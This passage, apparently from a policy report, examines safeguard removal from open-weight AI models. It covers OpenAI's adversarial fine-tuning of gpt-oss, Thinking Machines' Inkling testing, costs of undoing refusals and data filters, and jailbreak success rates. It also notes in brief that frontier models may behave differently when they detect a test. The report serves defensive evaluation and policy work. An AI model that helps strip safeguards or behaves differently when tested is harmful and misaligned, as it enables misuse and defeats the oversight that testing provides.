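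5. Check that general ability survives. TamperBench's limit of a 10% loss is a reasonable default, but the check should include the skills that the misuse would need. In the TamperBench experiments, scores on a test of practical biology research skills didn't rise and fall with MMLU-Pro scores. A model could pass the general check and still have become useless in a laboratory, or the reverse.

6. Give the model tools and search. A model with filtered training data can still use facts that it reads, so testing it without documents understates what it can do. Casper and colleagues add that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason repeatedly about a problem, can raise performance well above what its developer advertised. Testers can also measure how much a model helps people. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices who used several leading models answered biosecurity questions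 about four times as accurately as novices who had only ordinary web search.

7. Have outsiders repeat the test. They need the full weights, and they need them before the release. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with this kind of access one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models, along with curating the training data. Outsiders should also bring attacks that the developer hasn't seen, as the Institute did for Che's study.

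8. Fix in advance the result that would stop the release. The developer should write this down before step 3, so that it can't choose a limit to suit the scores. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, and allow only a restricted or staged release for one in the zone below it.

The stopping rule has to specify the grader as well as the score. Hossain and colleagues used two versions of the StrongREJECT grader. Under malicious attacks, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with the first version and 0.76 with the second, so a limit of 0.80 would have stopped the release with the first version but not the second.

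Test results also go out of date when the model changes. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release.

### What testing can't establish

Even a careful test measures danger indirectly. The ideal benchmark would put realistic, dangerous questions to a model and compare its answers with an expert's. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be a security risk. Their substitute assumes that a model that does well on harmless questions will do equally well on the dangerous requests it agrees to answer. It can also overstate the danger of models that know little, since a model that knows nothing but answers every request scores 0.25 by guessing on four-option questions. Two tests of the same subject can rank models differently. In Che's study,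 scores on WMDP and on the Institute's biology test had a correlation of only 0.64.

Existing tests also leave out many modifications. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has studied merging, quantization or distillation as deliberate attacks on models built to resist tampering. Che and colleagues included pruning, but at only one setting. The TamperBench experiments concern refusals and don't cover models with filtered training data, although the TamperBench software could test such models.

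Testing every attack with every setting would take too much computing. Hossain and colleagues report that the TamperBench sweep took about 6,700 fine-tuning runs for 21 small models. The attack on internal activity took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning attack, so they ran it with a single group of settings. On models with 32 and 70 billion weights, they tried only one or two kinds of attack. Each attempt takes more computing on a larger model, so testers can run fewer of them on the models likely to be most dangerous. Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know which attacks are essential and which are redundant, and knowing this would help a great deal.

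The hardest problem, which more money wouldn't solve, is that finding no danger in a model doesn't prove there is none. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, despite extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave differently outside a test.

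Even a mathematical proof covers only the attacks that fit its assumptions. Rosati's group proved that their training lock raises the curvature that slows fine-tuning, but also showed that an attacker can get around the lock by adding layers.

A test can still support a narrower claim. A developer might report, for example, that it tried six listed kinds of attack, with up to 300 million tokens of training data and 40 attempts each, and that none made the model more dangerous than open models already available. Qi and colleagues recommend limiting claims to well-defined and carefully examined threats. Manufacturers of safes similarly rate them to withstand common tools for 15 or 30 minutes.

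A bounded claim like this lets a developer compare two designs fairly and gives outsiders something definite to disprove. It can also justify holding a model back, since one successful attack within the budget refutes it. The budget has to match the resources of the strongest group that might share a modified copy. The claim also needs a date, since people will keep inventing new attacks.

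## What have developers tested before releasing weights?

Few developers have reported trying to make their own open-weight model as dangerous as possible before release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025. In July 2026, Thinking Machines described a similar exercise for its Inkling models in much less detail. Both companies relied heavily on comparisons with open models that were already available, and both released the weights after testing.

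### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI also tested what a capable attacker could turn gpt-oss into. It assumed an attacker who understood machine learning, could collect specialist data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI ran the tests on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

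OpenAI first removed gpt-oss's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while performance on general benchmarks stayed about the same. Refusal training therefore gave no lasting protection against an attacker who could train the model this way, and the safety of the release depended on how much the model could do once it stopped refusing.

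OpenAI then trained two specialised versions, neither of which it released. It trained the biology version to use a web browser and also trained it on expert material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI added those exercises because the model had trailed human experts most at this task in early experiments. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text.

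OpenAI used three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model o3 for comparison. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

### What the biology version could do

The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on OpenAI's four biology tests. The expert scores are the ones OpenAI used as human benchmarks.

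| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, in multiple-choice form | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
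| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The model beat the expert score only on the first test. It did well on biology knowledge but was weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, which a novice in a laboratory would probably need help with.

The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge doesn't mean much. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), o3 scores higher on that test, and Zhang gives the gap as 1.2 points. The model card's figures are for the final version of gpt-oss and the study's are for an earlier one, so they aren't strictly comparable.

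The comparison with other open models was uneven, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but in these four tests the other three models had neither advantage. When OpenAI compared those three models with the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing, at least one scored about as well or better on most tests.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried the model on longer design tasks and probed it by hand, and judged it less reliable than o3 overall.

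### Whether filtering the training data had helped

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. To see whether this made a difference, it compared gpt-oss on biology with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that hadn't had the same reduction. It first removed o4-mini's refusals the same way it had removed gpt-oss's. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than its general ability would predict, but it didn't.

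OpenAI concluded that filtering had produced no "easy wins" and suggested that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. The second point is weaker because OpenAI didn't test it, and elsewhere in the study OpenAI lists adding the filtered-out documents back as something that might raise the model's ability.

The result is also weak evidence about stricter filters, because a model can still learn a fact from the half of the documents that remain, especially if the fact appears in many of them. And the two models OpenAI compared differed in more than the filter, unlike those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the other differences could have hidden a modest effect.

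### What the hacking version could do

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model was still 3 points behind o3. OpenAI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on five simulated networks, and no model succeeded on any of them without hints.

There were fewer easy ways to improve the model's performance on hacking tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The browser didn't help much either, since the fine-tuned model didn't try to use it 74% of the time and found something useful with it only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon.

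An attacker can also simply try again. OpenAI modelled the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as

success(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If attempts are independent, α is 1. If the model tends to repeat the same mistakes, α is smaller, and each extra attempt adds less. For example, with *p* at 10%, reaching a 75% chance takes 14 attempts when α is 1 but about 170 when α is 0.5. From its own data, OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would be risky for someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system, but not for someone searching open-source code for flaws in private.

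These hacking results are now badly out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks without human guidance (Thinking Machines, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute has found in its tests that open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking.

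### Outside reviewers and the decision to release

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the study's researchers. Apart from SecureBio's own tests, they did not independently repeat the experiment.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. For example, it created TroubleshootingBench to test models on laboratory errors they couldn't have seen during training.

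One urgent recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from OpenAI's danger criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI rejected it, saying that dropping the test would leave a major gap. The decision could have affected the outcome, since the fine-tuned model had fallen short of experts on the test.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI says the results "contributed to" its decision to release the model.

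The study supports a fairly narrow claim. OpenAI used training methods that few attackers could match, but it acknowledges that its training data were limited and its tools simple. More data or better tools could have produced a more dangerous model. The hacking exercises also included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss model stayed below High because it wasn't capable enough, not because built-in safeguards worked. Fine-tuning removed its refusals almost completely, and OpenAI found no sign that its data reduction had worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the result alongside new methods for making models resist tampering, which can make it look like evidence that such safeguards work.

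### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026. The model has 975 billion weights, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and accepts text, images and audio. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported at the time that the company would release the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, only after testing. The company released Inkling-Small on July 30.

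Thinking Machines ran internal tests on two models, covering knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and many other kinds of harmful requests. One set of tests paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models in all of these tests.

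Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself. Scale AI looked for general misuse, while Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable people, including children and people at risk of suicide.

The third part was a fine-tuning study of the worst the models could do. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions with their refusals suppressed, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the same conclusion for the smaller model.

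The safety scores in the model cards come from two public tests. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, and FORTRESS has one set of adversarial prompts and one of harmless prompts. Higher scores in the model cards appear to be better on both tests, although higher StrongREJECT scores were worse in the tampering tests by Hossain and colleagues.

| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial prompts | FORTRESS, harmless prompts |
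|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Inkling-Small | 98.4% | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| GLM 5.2 (open) | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 99.8% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 98.7% | 96.0% | 55.1% |

These models score almost the same on StrongREJECT but differ more on FORTRESS, where Inkling does well for an open model. But both tests cover only the unmodified models. Neither model card includes weapons or hacking scores for the versions with suppressed refusals, which would be more useful. Without them, readers can't check how close Inkling came to a dangerous level, and the cards also don't let them check how much fine-tuning the company tried. OpenAI's study included much more that outsiders could examine and dispute.

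Thinking Machines doesn't claim to have built tamper resistance into Inkling. Its model cards say only that data curation "may include" filtering for safety or other purposes. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asks whether filtering reduces dangerous abilities and whether any safety training can survive later fine-tuning, and offers to fund research on such questions.

### How rarely developers report tampering tests

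Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards for ten widely downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025. They also read the documents for six image and video models, chosen because other researchers had linked such models to deepfakes. The table shows how many mentioned each kind of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Language models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
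|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training that resists tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of tampered versions | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace a model or its copies | 0 | 0 |

Gpt-oss was the only model with tampering tests. Even the figures for training data are generous, because a single sentence could count as a mention and some of the descriptions were of data for later safety training, not pretraining. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it. In that case, nobody outside the company can judge how well it worked.

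With Inkling, the list of developers that have run tampering tests grows to two. In the 2025 survey, the documents for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, mentioned none of the five safeguards. But in August 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of concerns about misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through its own servers and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write that account, so it isn't independent, and it doesn't mention whether the evaluations included fine-tuning.

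Security partners can start fixing the flaws a model finds, but they learn less about what it could do after retraining unless the developer lets them retrain it.

An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that hundreds of public benchmarks measure what AI models can do, but almost nothing systematically measures whether they are safe. It calls on developers to test, before releasing a model's weights, how well its refusals resist removal.

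### What official guidance asks for

Of the official bodies, the UK AI Security Institute addresses tampering most specifically. Its non-binding advice from August 2025 describes testing a model's worst-case abilities after adversarial fine-tuning as "a crucial step for open-weight releases". It also lists withholding a high-risk model's weights as an option. If a developer discovers a danger after release, the institute suggests stopping downloads and offering a safer replacement, which can at least slow the model's spread.

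The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including those with open licences, and a Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, test them adversarially, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. Anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risks also takes on a provider's duties. This rule could apply to a company that sells an adapted model, but it will do little to stop an anonymous person from removing the safeguards and uploading the result.

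In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build up its capacity to monitor open models and to act if their abilities grew, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Open models have become far more capable since then, so the 2024 conclusion is a poor guide to whether restrictions are justified today.

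China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has focused on responsibilities after release. Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Written prohibitions may influence companies, but they can't stop someone who intends to break them.

Researchers have moved towards requiring fine-tuning tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model, but acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. A regulator could require a developer to run such a test, but would still have to decide how much effort the developer must put into it.

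### Comparing each release with the last one

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both gave a lot of weight to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. A good argument for this is that if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, an attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking and probably done about as well, while other people would have lost a useful model. On a test of conversations about health, gpt-oss-120b scored nearly as high as o3. It can also run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which matters to a clinic with little money and confidential records.

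Marginal risk is hard to measure because the open models used for comparison keep changing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss somewhat better. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Gpt-oss posed less marginal risk than it had a few weeks earlier because of these newer models, although it was no less capable.

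Suppose the best open model has a danger score of B, and developers release a new model whenever it raises the score by no more than δ. After *n* such releases, the score can be as high as

B + nδ

If each release may score 3 points higher than the last, ten releases can raise the score from 50 to 80 without breaking the rule. Developers can also allow increases unintentionally. OpenAI notes that some of its scores are uncertain by several percentage points, so a model could be 3 points more dangerous than its predecessor and still count as no different.

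Releasing a powerful model without checking what fine-tuning could do to it also raises the baseline for later releases, because every later developer can point to that model as something attackers already have. Casper and colleagues found no report of tampering tests for 15 of the 16 models they surveyed, which suggests that such releases are the norm. New models can also build directly on earlier ones. According to Axios, Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of Inkling's training.

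OpenAI recognises the danger of many small steps and recommends that developers also consider absolute risk. Its High threshold is an absolute limit, because it doesn't move when competitors release better models. In the example above, a fixed limit of 65 would allow five releases and stop the sixth.

OpenAI applied the same High threshold to gpt-oss as to its closed models. But Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer has little control after release. They would also consider how well society can defend itself, so a model too dangerous to release this year might become acceptable after, say, companies that make DNA start checking orders for dangerous sequences. Thinking Machines similarly expects that better defences could make it safe to release a model it had held back.

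A fixed threshold may already matter. OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology from July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models about a year behind closed ones on a general measure of ability. If the same lag applied to biology, open models would have reached ChatGPT Agent's level around July 2026, the month Thinking Machines released Inkling. A finding that Inkling was similar to other open models couldn't show whether they had all reached that level.

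Scores can also stay level while a model becomes easier to misuse. Inkling-Small scores slightly higher than Inkling on some science and programming tests, but its compressed version needs 180 gigabytes of memory, compared with 600 for Inkling's. It can run on one Nvidia B300 processor instead of four, so more people can afford to use it. Thinking Machines considered whether accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use, but OpenAI based its comparison on test scores alone and listed ease of fine-tuning among the factors it had left out.

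A fixed limit works best before any developer has crossed it. Once a model above the limit is freely available, withholding a similar one does much less good, and the case for judging releases by marginal risk becomes stronger again. A single developer can't stop others from crossing the limit. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect of past releases and decide whether to change the threshold for new ones.

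## How cheaply are these safeguards undone, and does the cost still matter?

Laboratory studies measure resistance in steps or tokens, which gives little idea of who could afford the attack. Most of these figures convert to very small sums of money, but the conversion leaves out some expenses, which may be larger than those it includes.

### From tokens to dollars

Filtering has the best record against fine-tuning, so the long attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models is a fair one to price. The team fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to

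6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

Pretraining used 550 billion tokens, so the attack took about 1/1,800 as much computation as pretraining.

Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost of the same attack from the hours the team had reported. Four fine-tuning runs took roughly 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. They rounded one run up to 10 processor-hours, which comes to $50 at $5 an hour. The two methods agree well, because 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations in 10 hours is about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ per second, a little over a third of an H200's top speed, which is ordinary for training.

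$50 may not be enough for full recovery. Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as the upper end of what restores the lost performance, but *Deep Ignorance* describes its models as resisting an attack of that length. If that is right, full recovery costs more than $50. But Rosati's group got a filtered model from the same project past the group's own target in 126 steps. The long attack cost about half a cent per step, so 126 steps of the same size would cost 63 cents. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 80, but even $50 is less than many people pay for a month of phone service.

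Those are small models. The best figure for a large one comes from Anthropic, which removed the refusals from Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), this took about 2,200 processor-hours and cost roughly $4,400. Afterwards the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a team with practice would need closer to 600 hours.

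| Safeguard | Model | Processor-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered biology text | 6.9 billion weights | 10 | $50 |
| Filtered viral proteins | 3 billion weights | 12–20 | $47–79 |
| Refusals | GLM-5.3, first attempt | 2,200 | $4,400 |
| Refusals | GLM-5.3, practised team (estimate) | 600 | $1,200 |

The table doesn't show that refusals are harder to remove than a filter, because GLM-5.3 is far larger than the other two models. The hourly rates also differ. Anthropic's figures imply $2 an hour. At the $5 an hour that Maiwald's group assumed for an H200, the first attempt would have cost $11,000.

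An attacker with the right data could train a new model from scratch, so even a perfect safeguard of this kind can't make misuse cost more than that training would. For a model as small as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, the limit is about $90,000, the cost of pretraining it again at the same price per token (1,800 × $50).

The ceiling rises with the cost of the model. If an attack always took 1/1,800 of the pretraining computation, tampering with a model that cost $100 million to pretrain would cost about $56,000. This is only an illustration, because experiments so far have given conflicting results on whether that share rises or falls as models grow. But it gives some support to Maiwald and colleagues' suggestion that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

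### What the price leaves out

The $50 covers only processors. Maiwald and colleagues note that the figure assumes a suitable dataset is ready to use, and that some people who want to fine-tune a language model don't know how.

*Deep Ignorance* used a ready-made collection of papers for its attack. Someone trying to misuse the model would have to find such papers and judge which ones mattered, which is hard without knowing the field. This search takes much less work for protein models, because their data are mostly public, and for removing refusals, because that requires very little data.

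The effect of skill is harder to measure, but the two figures for GLM-5.3 give a rough idea. Anthropic's first attempt took 1,600 more hours of computation than it estimates a practised team would need. That is nearly three-quarters of the first attempt's total, so even a well-equipped laboratory apparently spent most of its computation learning how to do the job.

Failed attempts also add to the cost. Hossain's group tried 40 combinations of settings for each kind of fine-tuning, and 40 full-length attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* model, at $50 each, would cost $2,000. If the attacker also needed a month of skilled work to collect data and run the attacks, 160 hours at $50 an hour would add $8,000, for a total of $10,000. The wage and the hours are guesses, and AI coding agents are presumably reducing both, but labour could easily cost more than computing.

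An attacker also has to know when an attempt has worked. This is easy when the goal is to remove refusals, because the model either answers or declines. But a novice trying to restore a model's knowledge of virology may not be able to tell correct answers from confident nonsense. Laboratory studies avoid this problem because the researchers have an answer key.

### One modified copy can serve many people

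A safeguard only has to be removed once, because other people can then download the modified model for free. If 1,000 people use a copy that took $10,000 to make, the cost is $10 each. They still have to run the model, and Vonk points out that the weights of GLM-5.3 fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, which most people would have to rent. But renting can be cheap. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of the model turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack in eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

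Sharing changes what a higher cost can achieve. Suppose *m* groups are able to remove a safeguard, and each has an independent chance *s* of publishing the result. The chance that at least one copy appears is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If 100 groups are able to remove a model's safeguards and each independently has a 3% chance of doing so and publishing the result, the chance that at least one will is 95%. If the work becomes so expensive that only 10 groups can do it, the chance falls to 26%. These numbers are invented, but a higher cost probably helps only if it excludes most of the groups who might publish. Raising the cost from $5 to $50 excludes almost nobody, while raising it from $5,000 to $5 million might exclude nearly everyone except governments and large companies.

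With GLM-5.3, the cost of removing refusals excluded too few. Vonk reports that modified versions were online within days of its release.

It is also hard to determine who is accountable when these copies cause harm. Casper and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the many stages of modification and redistribution that open models pass through, often in several countries. Here, Z.ai published a model that usually refused harmful requests, other people published versions that didn't, and a third group decides how to use those versions.

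### Modified models in circulation

The largest public collection of these models is on ordinary websites. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these, so the platform has to decide which ones break the policy. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found other models with similar descriptions still available, and the company didn't answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

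The uploader of one of the remaining versions of GLM-5.3 claims that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Nobody seems to have checked this figure, but it falls within the range Anthropic reached in its own experiment. If it is accurate, an individual with no known institutional affiliation achieved about the same result as a leading laboratory.

People who make these modifications say most of the worry is misplaced. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process just turns a model into "an answering machine". Some people have legitimate reasons to want such a model. For example, a security researcher testing a company's own systems will ask many questions that look like an attacker's. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a large difference between their doing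 so and someone offering modified models to everyone.

Woodward's point suggests that platforms can raise the cost of finding a modified copy even where developers can't raise the cost of making one.

The evidence of harm is stronger for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their sources include a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. The safeguards on these models failed as we would expect from the cost figures, with somebody retraining a freely available model and others using the result.

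A count of 6,500 models is much weaker evidence of harm. Uploaders choose the tags, and one popular model can appear many times in different sizes and formats, so the number of distinct models is probably far smaller. Some will be broken or barely used. The count also misses copies on other sites, copies without the tags and copies that people never publish, and a careful criminal's model would probably be among these. It doesn't show how many downloaders had bad intentions, how many of those succeeded, or whether they would have managed as well with another tool. To answer the last question, someone would have to investigate crimes and work out what the model contributed.

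Abuse images are an exception because making the image is already a harm, whereas malicious code harms no one until somebody uses it against a target.

### Is it worth raising the cost?

Supporters of built-in safeguards usually accept that a determined attacker will get through. They argue that requiring more effort still stops casual misusers and gives everyone else time to prepare. The claim about casual misusers is true of someone who downloads the original model and stops at the first refusal. It is less true of someone willing to spend a few minutes looking for a modified copy, and modified copies of GLM-5.3 were available a few days after its release.

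Misusers can sometimes get past a model's safeguards without changing its weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The least successful technique, at 64%, left the weights unchanged. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Vonk advises some caution about this comparison because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models.

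The argument that safeguards delay misuse also looks weak for refusals. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in a staged release. Modified versions appeared within days of the weights' release, so the two-week delay may have lasted longer than the safeguard.

Closed release gave defenders much more time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Less than five months later, GLM-5.3 was available to anyone. It built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview.

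Other measurements show a similar gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that this earlier open model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, it matched a closed model from February. The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) cites researchers who think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

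So defenders have had roughly four to seven months between the release of a closed model and an open one of similar ability. Most of that time comes from open-model developers lagging behind closed-model developers, and built-in safeguards have added little to it. Filtering training data could add more for biology, but no one yet knows how long a misuser would need to find the removed texts.

Others think the cost is too low to matter against a serious attacker, and the figures support this view. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing when it tested gpt-oss. That would pay for removing GLM-5.3's refusals more than 200 times at Anthropic's first-attempt price. Undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs $50, which is 20,000 times less than that budget. Even a tenfold gain in resistance would raise the cost to only $500.

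*Guardrails Under Test*, the CTC Sentinel article that called for testing whether refusals resist removal, takes this pessimistic view. It judges that safeguards can probably be removed from all open-weight models, which could make a release "potentially catastrophically irreversible". But in its own pilot run of a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, almost a third of responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing terrorist activity, even with the safeguards in place. This complicates the case slightly, because removing safeguards from models that already help that often adds less risk than removing them from a model that never helped.

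A third group argues that the debate gives too much attention to safeguards, because other barriers do more to prevent harm. Eiras and colleagues supported responsible open release in 2024, and Kapoor's group found that most of the misuse studies it reviewed hadn't shown what open models added to existing risks. Lambert (2026) makes a more recent version of the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since there was little public evidence of serious change more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3.

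A wave of critical software flaws followed in October. Lambert still largely stands by the original claim, but is nervous about it and concedes that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who hadn't expected a difficult period. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get victims to the page, and Firefox's developers could fix the flaw.

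This is a good reason to doubt that cheap removal leads straight to disaster. The October disclosures don't refute it, since defenders will also find more flaws as models improve. But two months is a short time to judge by, and successful break-ins often stay hidden for longer. The barriers may also be getting lower. Anthropic says that one of its researchers had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention, and that the model found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The researcher was an expert, so this doesn't show what a novice could do, but the model did several of the steps that Lambert counts as obstacles.

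How much the other barriers help also depends on the harm. Someone making a biological weapon needs practical skill, as well as materials and equipment that a modified chatbot doesn't supply. Someone making abuse images faces hardly any other barrier once a modified model is available, which may be why the evidence of harm is clearest there.

The remaining position is that release should depend on how capable a model is. *Beyond the Binary* proposes capability-based release tiers instead of a single choice between open and closed. The cost figures support at least part of this idea. If a few thousand dollars can remove a large model's refusals, a developer choosing a tier should consider what the model can do without them. *Guardrails Under Test* makes a similar distinction, in which capability limits how much help a model could give and safeguards affect how much it gives.

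A tier system could still account for the cost of removing a safeguard. In a middle tier, where the main worry is fraud or harassment by people with little skill, a safeguard that costs $10,000 to undo might prevent some harm, as long as platforms also take down modified copies. For a model that could help a well-funded group cause mass casualties, $10,000 would be a trivial expense, and the developer would do better to assume that the safeguard isn't there.
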